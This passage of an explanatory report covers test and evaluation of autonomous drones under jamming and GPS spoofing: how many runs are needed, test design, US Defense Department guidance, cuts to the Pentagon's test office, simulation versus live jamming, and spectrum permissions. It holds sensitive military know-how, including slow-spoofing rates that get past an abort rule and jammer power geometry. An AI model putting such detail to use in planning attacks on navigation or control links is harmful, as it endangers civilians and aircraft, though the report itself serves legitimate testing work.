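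The values are judgements, and the tolerable rate is sensitive to them. Doubling the harm to 1,800 cuts the rate in the middle row from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. A captain who has to cross open ground at 05:36 is badly placed to set that number, so headquarters should probably do it in advance. A favourable result does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

### Counting the runs

Let reliability, R, be the chance that a single run passes without a failure. If runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A drone that only just falls short of the required reliability has about that chance of passing by luck. Testers who accept a 5 per cent risk of being fooled need Rⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

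n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For 90 per cent reliability the result is 28.4, so the test needs 29 runs. For 95 per cent it needs 59 and for 99 per cent 299. Dividing three by the tolerable failure rate gives nearly the same answers and is easier to do in the field.

Testers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a drone below the required standard would pass the test at most one time in 20. A drone that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of meeting that standard.

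Many good drones will also fail under the zero-failure rule. A drone with 95 per cent reliability has only a 23 per cent chance of passing the 29 runs needed to demonstrate 90 per cent reliability. Testers can allow one failure if they fly 46 runs, which raises that drone's chance of passing to 32 per cent, or two if they fly 61, which raises it to 41 per cent. But they have to choose the plan beforehand, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass almost any drone. A drone with exactly 90 per cent reliability has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single 29-run series, but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

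All these figures assume independent runs, an unchanged system and representative conditions, and a field exercise tends to violate all three. It usually involves one or two jammers and a few crews in one place for about a week. Five drones that take off in the same hour fly in the same wind, light and jamming. If each day's conditions entirely decided the outcome, 30 flights without a failure over six days would count as six trials, which demonstrate a reliability of only about 61 per cent. The effective number of trials is probably between six and 30, but it can't be determined from the flight count alone.

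Engineers at an exercise naturally want to fix what goes wrong, but after a fix, the earlier runs are tests of a different drone. Some systems also change on their own. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The guidebook warns that test results for systems that keep learning in use show only how the system performed at the time of the test.

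Unrepresentative test conditions are the hardest problem to spot, because the calculation is the same whichever jammer is used. If a drone completed 299 runs without a failure against a weak jammer over a desert, its commander would still know very little about how it would perform against a strong jammer in a valley with a village.

### Clear flights and jammed flights

Suppose a test report lists 50 flights and three failures, a failure rate of 6 per cent. Forty of the flights were in clear air, and one of them failed, a rate of 2.5 per cent. The other ten were under jamming, and two failed, a rate of 20 per cent. The overall figure of 6 per cent matches neither condition and depends heavily on the tester's decision to fly four clear flights for every jammed one. With ten clear flights and forty jammed ones, the same two failure rates would have given an overall rate of 16.5 per cent.

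Ten flights are also too few to establish the failure rate under jamming. With two failures in ten, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 51 per cent, meaning that a drone with that failure rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of failing two times or fewer. The test therefore does not rule out a drone that fails on half its jammed flights. Pooling all 50 flights lowers the limit to about 15 per cent, but that figure combines jammed and unjammed flights, and the commander asked only about jammed ones.

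The two failures in ten might be bad luck, as the drone's maker could object. If jamming made no difference, at least two of the three failures would still fall among the ten jammed flights about one time in ten. But to delegate, the commander needs evidence that the drone is reliable under jamming, not proof that jamming harms it, and these ten flights don't provide that evidence.

Testers can also pool results inadvertently when they use Bayesian methods, which the guidebook recommends. These methods start from prior knowledge and update it as results arrive, and they can save flights when the prior knowledge is relevant. But a tester who gave the 40 clear flights full weight as prior knowledge would expect a failure rate under jamming of about 8 per cent, while one who began by treating every rate as equally likely would expect 25 per cent. The difference comes entirely from flights without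 jamming, so a test report should state what prior the tester used and where it came from.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Unlike an autopilot, which follows fixed rules, a recognition program gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program's answers match the labels on a set of pictures. Training constrains the answers only for pictures reasonably like those. The program still gives an answer for any other picture, sometimes with a high confidence score. If most of the guns in the training pictures stood on churned mud, the program may have learned partly to recognise mud.

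Jamming can change what a drone's camera sees, even though it doesn't affect the camera itself. A drone that loses satellite navigation may fly lower to find landmarks, drift off course and approach the guns from behind, or arrive twenty minutes late in worse light. A rule such as "turn back at 20 per cent fuel" works just as well in those conditions, but a recognition program may not. Testing the radio under jamming and the recognition program on a bench would miss this problem, since each could pass alone. If learned software also navigates, a spoofed signal may itself be unlike anything in the training data.

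Learned components are also hard to predict between test points. A radio engineer who has measured a receiver at two levels of jamming can usually estimate its performance at a level in between. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that black-box components may have no physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, so a similar estimate for a recognition program is closer to a guess.

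Daniels recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, with people playing the enemy. This is sound advice, although testers can only sample such conditions. Besides counting failures, they can check whether the drone detects that its surroundings are unfamiliar and gives up its permission to attack. A drone that reliably does so needs less testing in unfamiliar conditions than one that doesn't.

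### Covering many conditions with few flights

The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces. It also notes that repeating a trial under identical conditions shows how much the system's behavior varies but little about how it would behave in other conditions. Fifty-nine flights past the same jammer on the same sunny afternoon would therefore meet the formula's number without testing the system in other weather, over other terrain or against other jammers.

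Even a modest list of conditions quickly produces an unmanageable number of combinations. The list below has five factors with four settings each, which makes 1,024.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Jammer type | Noise on the control link; noise on satellite navigation; noise on both; spoofed satellite signal |
| Power at the drone | Barely noticeable; intermittent loss; steady loss; far more than needed |
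| Geometry | Jammer near the launch point; near the target; off to one side; moving |
| Terrain | Open fields; ridge and valley; woodland; edge of a village |
| Weather and light | Clear; rain; low cloud; dusk |

Sixteen well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings from different rows, once each. Spoofing, for example, would occur once with each kind of terrain and once with each kind of weather. Testers call this combinatorial testing, and it works well when one or two conditions together are enough to cause a failure. Sixteen flights include only a quarter of the three-way combinations, so a drone that fails only when spoofing, a valley and low cloud occur together would probably pass. Some pairings also make no physical sense, so testers have to rearrange the plan to avoid them.

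A plan like this is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often they happen. Each kind of terrain appears in just four flights, and four clean flights demonstrate a reliability of only about 47 per cent. The guidebook recommends testing in sequence, using early results to choose later flights. If the drone performs poorly over woodland under strong jamming, the next dozen flights should take place in those conditions. Testers should then leave those flights out of the overall failure rate, because they chose them for being difficult.

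To support the delegation itself, testers could fly 59 further runs in a mix of conditions that matches the expected mission. If all were clean, they would show 95 per cent reliability for that mix, but not against each type of jammer. Showing the same reliability separately for four types would take 236 runs. A commander who cannot get that many can narrow the delegation instead, for example by withdrawing permission to attack in low cloud or at dusk, which rules out some missions but requires far fewer test flights.

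### Opponents who adapt

An enemy, unlike the weather, studies the drone for weaknesses. Suppose a drone fails on 2 per cent of flights against each of three jamming techniques and 60 per cent against a fourth. Its average failure rate over an equal mix is 16.5 per cent, but an opponent who finds out about the fourth technique will use nothing else, and the rate will rise to 60 per cent. The enemy can also respond to the commander's limits. If the drone never attacks within 100 metres of an unlisted vehicle, the enemy will eventually protect its guns by parking unlisted vehicles beside them.

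A drone has no fixed failure rate against an opponent who keeps learning, because the rate depends on what the opponent has learned so far. More flights against old techniques do not help predict it. Testers can report the worst result alongside the average and assign a team of specialists to defeat the drone. The team's report should state how much time, equipment and inside knowledge it had. If the team fails to defeat the drone in two weeks, that is evidence about what a similar team could do in two weeks, but an enemy with a captured drone may have months. Results of jamming tests should therefore carry a review date. Limits on area, time and number of attacks remain useful because they contain the damage from unforeseen failures, provided the jamming has not also defeated the means of enforcing them.

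### What US guidance requires

American military testing has two main stages. Developmental testing helps makers find and correct faults, and operational testing checks whether the finished system works for its users in realistic conditions. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the department's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how.

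The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to keep a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. This set must include examples unlike those in training, to show whether the system copes with changing conditions. Test plans must identify and prioritise test cases within the system's performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, to account for circumstances that could push it outside its expected limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is difficult with a drone that nobody can see or contact. Live-fire testing must include attempts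 to deceive the AI and corrupt its data.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures mature. It would therefore only partly cover a drone that learned its evasive manoeuvres by reinforcement learning. The manual also doesn't set a number of runs or a pass mark, reasonably, since the tolerable failure rate depends on the mission and the fallback. But a programme can therefore follow the procedures and still fly only ten jammed runs, unless somebody with authority objects.

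The September 2025 guidebook gives advice on developmental testing, though it notes that department regulations require the statistical approach it describes. It tells testers to list the factors that matter, build a matrix of test conditions, plan for limits on what they can control, and quantify the uncertainty in the results. It treats simulation as a complement to live tests, never a replacement. A separate volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more broadly.

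No test could prove that a system will work "without question, in every scenario", though *A Decisive Shift*, an article in the trade magazine *Inside Unmanned Systems*, describes the new frameworks as requiring vendors to prove this. Neither the manual nor the autonomy guidebook demands it. In the same article, Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, accepts that nobody can test AI exhaustively under every condition, and names adapting adversaries and lost communications among the difficulties.

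### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In the past, the person most likely to object to ten jammed runs worked for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports on the results independently of the services buying the weapons, though it does not usually run the tests itself. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and to end contractor support within seven days. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he promised savings of more than $300 million a year and blamed redundant functions for slowing the delivery of weapons.

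Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that staffing had partly recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but unevenly. The land warfare section, which would probably handle an infantry company's drone, went from 19 posts to four and then back to five. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not account for the whole drop, because some of the programmes that left the list had been cancelled, had merged with others or had finished testing.

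For jamming, the loss of expertise may matter more than the fall in headcount. Staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, and that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Ending the support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO found no confirmed case of this happening.

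The office may have missed many small drones even before the cuts. As of February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts under the "middle tier" procedure, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid operational testing. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Democrats on the armed services committees argue that the Pentagon is not doing so and ask what risks it is accepting in electronic warfare.

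Outsiders now find it harder to learn how earlier weapons failed. On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, arguing that adversaries could use AI to assemble vulnerability profiles from them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). On 17 August the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still reachable on the office's website, though no longer linked there, and posted links to copies. Authorised personnel with a military access card can still read the reports officially, so an American commander has probably lost little. Researchers and small drone makers without such cards have lost official access.

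## Choosing between simulation, signal injection and live jamming

Supporting a claim that a drone fails less than 5 per cent of the time takes 59 runs without a failure. That would mean nearly thirty hours of live jamming if each flight lasted half an hour and the drones flew one at a time. An infantry company is unlikely to get that much, so most of its runs will have to take place in simulators, on test benches or in exercises without jamming. Each of these leaves out some effects of real jamming, which matters mainly if those effects would make the drone fail.

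### Desktop and virtual simulation

A desktop simulation can be as simple as a map, a clock and somebody who knows the drone's settings. In a virtual simulation, people sit at realistic controls and operate a drone that exists only in software. In both, the jamming is calculated. A crude simulator draws a circle round the jammer and cuts the link inside it, while a better one calculates signal strength from power, distance and terrain.

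How much a simulation tests the machine depends on which software flies the simulated drone. With the real autopilot, engineers can run thousands of flights overnight and find rules that contradict each other. If a programmer has written a substitute, the engineers are testing how that programmer thinks the drone behaves. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* describes the usual order of work, in which the US Army Research Laboratory simulates robots' responses to terrain, sensor inputs and threats before testing them live.

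Simulation can include aircraft that nobody has fielded. NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command control goal* describes an experiment in which the Army simulated its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft and used Chinook helicopters as stand-ins in the desert. A staff can learn how to plan around a new aircraft this way, but not how the aircraft will behave when its radio fails.

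For a commander, the main benefit of simulation is practice with failures. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, cite an experiment with construction robots in which people who trained in virtual reality became more aware of the situation than people who trained with real machines. The virtual group had seen failures that were too dangerous to stage. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), from the US Navy's training research centre, favour using data from early design and testing to simulate uncrewed systems for training while the real ones are still immature and risky to fly. The simulator then needs updating whenever the design changes, or crews will learn to work with an outdated version of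 the drone.

The Army Research Laboratory published the results of a larger trial of this approach on 30 September 2026. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme and a shared set of launched effects, which are small drones released from other platforms. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. Their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. The researchers concluded that this kind of human-machine teaming was feasible under the conditions they tested.

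Those results are encouraging about workload but provide little evidence about trust under jamming. The article's phrase "contested conditions" can cover anything from occasional interference to no contact at all, and a soldier who has lost contact with every robot may have a light workload because there is nothing to control. The 13 soldiers also learned together in one formation, so for some purposes the study is closer to one trial than to 13. As Military Times points out, it did not show a real brigade manoeuvring with autonomous systems. A separate study from the same laboratory lists soldier-robot trust and communications among the subjects that need more research. The US Army's *Research suggests soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes an earlier simulation with West Point cadets that did examine trust, but mainly to find ways of measuring it in a vehicle gunnery team.

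A live test suggests that the simulated crew may be too small. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) reports that one unit testing early robotic combat vehicles decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, not the two the Army had expected. The simulated formation had one. The software and tasks may have differed, so this doesn't refute the laboratory's finding, but somebody should repeat the comparison with real vehicles before cutting the crew.

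Fighter pilots face a similar problem with uncrewed wingmen, which the US Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Defense News reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises key to building pilots' trust in them. *Training Could Help Build Trust in Autonomous Systems, Industry Panel Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Tony Bacarella of Elbit America arguing that synthetic environments let crews train quickly for many missions. Krystle Carr of Boeing agreed that companies can do a lot digitally at first, but said they still have to fly prototypes to check that the digital results are real. Both work for companies with products to sell, so Carr's caveat carries more weight than the enthusiasm.

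*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a pilot giving high-level directives to a wingman built by Anduril. A pilot who works this way has to know how the wingman will respond to each directive, and a simulator is a good place to learn this. An instructor can cut the data link halfway through an attack, ask the pilot where the wingman will be in two minutes, then reveal the answer. In real jamming, the pilot may never find out where the wingman went. The exercise becomes less useful the more the simulator's software differs from the version on the aircraft.

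Armed forces also mix real and simulated equipment in one exercise, which they call live, virtual and constructive training. "Constructive" means that software simulates both the people and their machines. The US Marine Corps is building such a system, called Project Tripoli. In an Army experiment, real drones, which the Army calls launched effects, flew into a simulated contested area at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, looked for targets and passed data to Fort Sill in Oklahoma, according to the US Army's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires*. Such a mix can test the drones' cameras and the network that carries their data. But if the jamming exists only in software, the drones' receivers are not actually jammed.

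### Declaring the link lost

The simplest outdoor exercise needs only a controller to tell the operator that the link has gone. The operator turns away from the screen, and the staff carry on without the drone. The drone itself is unaffected, so the exercise tests only the plan and the staff, who soon encounter any exceptions they have not decided how to handle.

The announcement also removes the need to diagnose the fault. Under real jamming, the picture may stutter for a minute, and the operator has to work out whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a loose plug. A controller can restore some of that doubt by switching off the ground station's transmitter without telling the operator, while a safety pilot stands by on another frequency. The drone then actually loses its control link and follows its link-loss settings. But its satellite navigation still works, so it flies home more reliably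 than it would if an enemy were jamming both the link and the navigation signals.

### Signal injection

In signal injection, an engineer unplugs the receiver's aerial, connects a signal generator by cable and plays satellite signals mixed with noise, or a false set of signals. Alternatively, software can corrupt the position data after it leaves the receiver, even while the drone is flying. Neither method broadcasts anything, and engineers can repeat the same attack after every software change. The cable method tests the receiver and everything that uses its output, while the software method tests only how the autopilot handles bad data.

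An afternoon of cable tests can show a commander when the drone starts to drift as the noise rises, how long it takes to detect the problem and which rule it then applies. But these tests leave out the aerial, which provides much of the resistance to jamming on better-protected aircraft. A controlled reception pattern antenna has several elements, and its electronics combine their signals to cancel jamming from particular directions. To test that by cable, engineers have to feed each element a slightly different signal, timed as if it had come from the jammer's direction.

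Johnson, Lee and Ascencio, three engineers at the US Air Force Test Center, found signal injection impractical for most of their aircraft. They explain in *Developmental Test NAVFEST* (2018) that the Air Force's own injection system worked with only a few types of GPS antenna and electronics, and that adapting it and proving it in flight would probably have cost too much. Injection is much easier on a small drone with a single antenna and an accessible connector.

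### Shielded chambers and attached jammers

A shielded chamber is a room with metal walls that keep radio signals in and a foam lining that absorbs reflections. Testers can put the complete drone inside, switch on all its radios and transmit jamming at it from any angle. Unlike signal injection, this tests the aerial and reveals any interference between the drone's own transmitters and receivers. But the drone stays on a stand, and the chamber doesn't reproduce the reflections it would encounter in a valley. The test gives the commander little more than a chart of the directions from which jamming does most harm, although that may be enough to change a route.

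An attached jamming simulator is a small transmitter fixed to the drone, or a device that adds noise between the drone's aerial and receiver. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a simulator this close to the aerial needs very little power. In open space, a 100-watt jammer six kilometres away delivers about as much power to the aerial as a three-microwatt transmitter one metre away. Even a transmitter that weak may need permission.

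With this equipment, the drone can fly a real mission over real ground, and the staff can lose contact with it without anyone jamming other users nearby. A program can raise the noise as the drone approaches an imaginary jammer. But the noise always comes from the same spot on the airframe, so an aerial that cancels distant jamming may perform much better or worse than it would in combat. Unless the program accounts for terrain, flying behind a hill also does not reduce the noise.

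### What changes in the open air

Outdoors, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal changes with every kilometre flown. With similar aerials and clear lines of sight, the ratio at the drone is

(jammer's power / operator's power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

Suppose an operator transmits at 1 watt and the drone flies straight towards a 10-watt jammer 18 kilometres from the operator. When the drone is 6 kilometres from the operator, the jamming it receives is 2.5 times as strong as the operator's signal, and at 12 kilometres it is 40 times as strong. Terrain can change these ratios. A ridge can block the jammer, the operator or both, and a signal that bounces off a barn roof can strengthen or cancel the direct one, depending on the drone's position to within a few centimetres.

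The drone's attitude also affects how much jamming it receives, because an aerial is more sensitive in some directions than others and the airframe shields it from part of the sky. When the drone banks, a jammer can move from a direction in which the aerial receives poorly to one in which it receives well. Live flight may not be the best way to measure this. Johnson and colleagues report that F-22 engineers tried to calculate the airframe's shielding from flight data, but too many other things were changing at once. They suggest mounting a model of the aircraft on a pole instead.

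Several emitters together can defeat equipment that copes with each one alone. The F-16 and F-35 that Johnson and colleagues describe had antennas with seven elements, which in theory can cancel jamming from at most six directions at once, so a test with one jammer is weak evidence of how they would perform against seven. Some of the emitters may be friendly, such as a drone's video transmitter, which sits close to its satellite receiver, or a jammer the company uses to stop enemy drones. Testers will find faults caused by such combinations only if they have everything on at the same time.

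More realistic training usually costs more, but an opponent who adapts is an exception. In a simulation, two people at keyboards can play a jamming crew that changes frequency whenever the drone recovers. A live event must stay within the frequencies and hours in its permit, and Johnson and colleagues list the "disciplined, scripted" setting of their event as one of its strengths. Scripting suits measurement, but the Army Research Laboratory's simulated formation faced an enemy with more freedom.

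### Live jamming and NAVFEST

Live jamming combines the effects of the aerial, the terrain and the flying, but few units can afford it alone. NAVFEST, short for Navigation Festival, spreads the cost by letting several organisations use the same period of GPS jamming. Johnson and colleagues describe the first NAVFEST for developmental testers, held at Edwards Air Force Base in California in August 2017.

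The 746th Test Squadron spread 14 jammers over an oval about 40 nautical miles long and ran them for up to five hours on each of three nights. At the strongest point, the jamming was about 95 decibels above the GPS signal, or roughly three billion times as powerful. Eight test aircraft of five types, including the B-2 bomber and the F-35 fighter, flew 13 sorties through it. Army special operations soldiers and tanker crews trained under the same jamming, and two university laboratories made about 20 short flights with small drones. Splitting the fees for setting up and running the jammers saved hundreds of thousands of dollars.

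Teams that shared the jamming had to accept a layout chosen for other users. The organisers pointed the beams upwards to meet at 20,000 to 30,000 feet, which suited bombers and fighters. A Stanford University team flew an eight-rotor drone below 400 feet and found the jamming too weak to produce useful data. The University of Illinois team also wanted stronger jamming at ground level next time. The jammers attacked only GPS, so a company that brought its drone would have kept its control link and learned little about losing contact.

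The event also showed how difficult it is to measure jamming's effect on navigation. To know how far a jammed aircraft has strayed, testers need its true position, but the usual reference system at Edwards also relied on GPS. The team used tracking radars instead, but had only two each night.

Johnson and colleagues planned a second event with several kinds of jamming signal, different geometries and more small drones. DIESEL, an Army experiment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, covers more than satellite navigation. The US Army's *ADS-CFT advances Technical, Operational experimentation* describes it as an open-air setting with degraded communications, where participants can test systems that use various parts of the radio spectrum.

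### Whether simulation can stand in for live jamming

In principle, the case for replacing live jamming with simulation is fairly strong. Engineers understand how radio waves spread, they can measure a receiver on a bench, and a simulator can include enemy techniques that no army would broadcast in peacetime. NAVFEST supports part of this case. Before the event, engineers used a program called GIANT to predict the jamming. During the event, an instrumented C-12 aircraft measured the actual jamming strength in a grid at several altitudes, and the engineers corrected the model to match. GIANT could then estimate the jamming at every point on an aircraft's path.

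Near the ground, the same program was badly wrong. It predicted jamming of 30 to 40 decibels at the Stanford team's first site, but the drone received too little there to be useful. This was a known limitation of GIANT, but it affects the heights at which an infantry company's drone flies. If the team had trusted the forecast and only counted completed flights, it could have credited the drone with six flights through jamming that barely reached it.

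To validate a simulator, testers should record its predictions before the live flights and then compare them with the results. The flights should include places and jammers that were not used to tune the model. Testers should compare predictions and results at every stage, from the jamming at the aerial to the receiver's response, the position error and the drone's decision, because errors at different stages can cancel out. For example, a simulator that exaggerates both the jamming and the receiver's resistance to it may predict the right number of lost drones, but get the number wrong when the drones are fitted with a new aerial.

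Counting failures alone is a weak check on a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts a 5 per cent failure rate and the true rate is 20 per cent. In 20 live flights, testers should see about four failures, where the simulator predicts one. If they reject the simulator only when they see four or more failures, which keeps the risk of rejecting a good one below 5 per cent, they will detect this error only about 59 per cent of the time. Signal strength and position error are more informative because testers can compare them with the simulator's predictions throughout each flight, although readings a second apart are far from independent.

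A simulator for training commanders also needs testing to check whether people behave in it as they do in the real setting. Dallas and colleagues gave 28 people the same job, half of them in real buildings and half in an on-screen replica. Each person protected two computer servers from intruders and overheating, with help from patrolling robots that sent alerts. After three 15-minute trials, the two groups did not differ significantly in trust scores, performance or awareness of the situation.

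The two groups reached those results in different ways. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, liked to check alerts for themselves and talked about the robots as tools, "glorified security cameras" in one person's words. Those at the screen tended to patrol and to treat the robots as assistants, and they found the task more mentally demanding. Their trust was based on alerts that had been reliable so far, and jamming takes away that kind of evidence.

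Dallas and colleagues still call virtual simulation a high-fidelity proxy for performance and general human factors. That seems generous, because with 14 people in each group the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It also didn't involve jamming the robots. A comparable test for commanders would run the same mission in both settings, cut the link at the same moment and compare their decisions, reasons and reported trust.

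A simulator that passed such checks could reasonably replace many live flights in conditions that fall between those already measured, such as a jammer at eight kilometres when testers have data for six and ten. Testers would still need live jamming to measure the effect of a new jamming technique, a new aerial or a much lower flight path before relying on the simulator for it.

### Matching each decision to an environment

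To choose an environment, a planner can take each row of the delegation table, identify its most likely serious failure and ask what must be present for that failure to occur. That might be only the written rules, or it might be the staff, the receiver, the aerial or a real hillside. The planner can then start with the cheapest environment that contains it. Before trusting a clean result, the team should plant a known fault, such as a wrong landing site, and check that the exercise exposes it. For the company's drone, the choices might look like this.

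| Decision | Likely failure | Cheapest environment able to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Drone drifts out of its corridor without satellite navigation | Flight with position data blocked in software |
| Search area | Staff assume that they can still move it | Declared link loss |
| Identification | Software mistakes a harvester seen from an unfamiliar angle | Live flight along the path a jammed drone would take, with no jammer |
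| Engagement | Drone and operator follow different columns as the link flickers | Injection at both ends of the link |
| Abort | Slow spoofing leaves the permission to attack in force | Desktop simulation, then injection |
| Recovery | Drone loses its position in a low turn between hills | Live jamming at the planned height |

The abort row shows how the method works. The commander's rule withdraws permission to attack if the drone's estimated position error passes 100 metres or if its satellite position disagrees with the camera fix. Suppose an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite position and shifts it by half a metre a second, too slowly for the drone's motion sensors to register. The drone is searching uniform fields, where its camera can pick out a gun but cannot match any landmark. The estimated error stays small and no camera fix contradicts the false position, so the rule does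 not withdraw permission.

The commander needs only a map and a pencil to find the gap in the rule. The drone's calculated position is wrong by 120 metres after four minutes and by 500 metres after nearly 17. The search lasts 18 minutes and the farm is 500 metres outside the box, so by the end the drone could treat the farm as a place it may attack. The commander adds a rule that permission lapses two minutes after the last camera fix. At that rate of spoofing, this limits the error to about 60 metres when the drone attacks, provided that each new fix exposes the false position.

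Engineers should use signal injection to test whether the drone obeys the new rule. They feed the receiver a slowly shifting position by cable and play video of plain fields to the camera software. They should vary the speed of the shift, because an enemy will vary it too. At ten minutes a run, 59 runs take about ten hours.

The bench test assumes that the false signal reaches the receiver, but the aerial may keep it out. A satellite aerial faces the sky and a spoofer on the ground transmits from below, so the drone may be safe in level flight and exposed in a turn. A chamber test can measure this difference. Ten live flights at the planned height, with signal strength logged, would then show whether the chamber results hold over real fields. At half an hour each, the flights would fit into one five-hour night. If the spoof succeeds where the chamber results ruled it out, the bench runs still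 show how the drone reacts, but the estimate of how often it will have to react is wrong.

A drawback of the new rule is that the drone will often lose permission to attack over uniform fields and return with its munitions. The staff can rehearse this without equipment. A controller declares the link lost at 05:06, says nothing for forty minutes and then gives the commander a report that the drone made no attacks, ten minutes after the company was due to cross.

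## Getting permission to jam signals for training

A company could complete ten live flights under a false satellite signal in one night, but getting permission for that night can take months. Even on its own base, where the Army may own all the land the drone crosses, the company may have no right to transmit the false signal or jam the drone's control link. Radio waves travel beyond the base, and airliners passing overhead use the same GPS signals as the drone.

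### Who controls the spectrum and the airspace

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates use of the American radio spectrum by companies, private citizens, and state and local governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, manages federal use, including the military's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls civil airspace and reviews requests to jam frequencies that aircraft depend on. A base commander who wants to jam signals for training therefore needs agreement from people outside the chain of command, some of whom have no particular interest in the training.

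The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011) is the main public record of how a unit gets that agreement. A new edition followed in December 2013, but the Range Commanders Council's *Spectrum Management Guidelines for National and Service Test and Training Ranges* (2017) lists that edition as available only to people with official credentials. Offices and deadlines may have changed since 2011, so a unit should confirm them with its spectrum manager, the person who handles radio frequencies for a base or range.

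Outside the military's electronic warfare ranges, neither the FCC nor NTIA recognises electronic attack as an authorised service, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A unit may still jam signals outside those ranges after proper coordination, provided it does not harm authorised users. Because licensed users have a right to operate without interference, the unit's permission is weaker than their rights and can end in the middle of a flight.

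The military can't simply overrule the civilian agencies. The Department of Defense is one of 19 federal agencies competing for spectrum through NTIA's advisory committee, and the Range Commanders Council warns that the department can legally be refused access for "any number of technical or political reasons".

### A request from start to finish

The frequency largely determines who has to approve the request. In the 2011 manual, "national" coordination sends the request to the service's frequency office in Washington, which consults the other agencies. "Local" coordination usually goes no further than a military coordinator for the area. The table shows how the manual treated some frequencies that matter to the company.

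| Target of the jamming | Frequencies (MHz) | Coordination in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Common control and video links on small drones | 902–928; 2,400–2,483.5; 5,650–5,850 | Local |
| Military and air traffic radios | 225–400 | National, with the FAA |
| GPS, the two older civil and military signals | Around 1,228 and 1,575 | National, with the FAA |
| Some mobile-phone bands | 1,710–1,755; 2,110–2,155 | National |

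Jamming a cheap drone's control link may therefore need only local agreement, while jamming its satellite navigation needs national approval. The control link probably gets lighter treatment because it shares its bands with Wi-Fi routers and other unlicensed devices, which have little legal protection from interference. But an enemy can also jam outside those bands. A jammer that swept from 400 MHz to 6,000 MHz would cross many bands that need national approval, so the jamming that is easiest to arrange covers a rather narrow range of frequencies.

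The manual exempts jamming simulators attached to a unit's own radios from special clearance if they stay within the frequency, power, bandwidth and location already assigned to those radios. The unit must still check with its service's contact that the exemption applies.

For a national band, the company's request goes first to the Army's local contact, then to the area frequency coordinator if the base lies in or within line of sight of a coordinator's area. Coordinators manage the crowded spectrum around test ranges. The request then goes to the Army Spectrum Management Office, which must receive it at least 60 days before the first transmission. The office consults the FAA and FCC headquarters, which normally answer within 30 days, and issues any approval at least ten working days before the start.

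The request has to describe the jamming in enough detail for an outsider to work out whom it might affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the jammer's coordinates, the area and heights of any flights, the hours, the length of each transmission, and the antenna's gain and direction. The unit must give worst-case settings, so if it usually runs a jammer at 5 watts but might use 50, it must list 50. It should also mention hills that would block the signal and explain which details are flexible. For example, if the unit can start at midnight instead of 18:00, the FAA could agree to the later time.

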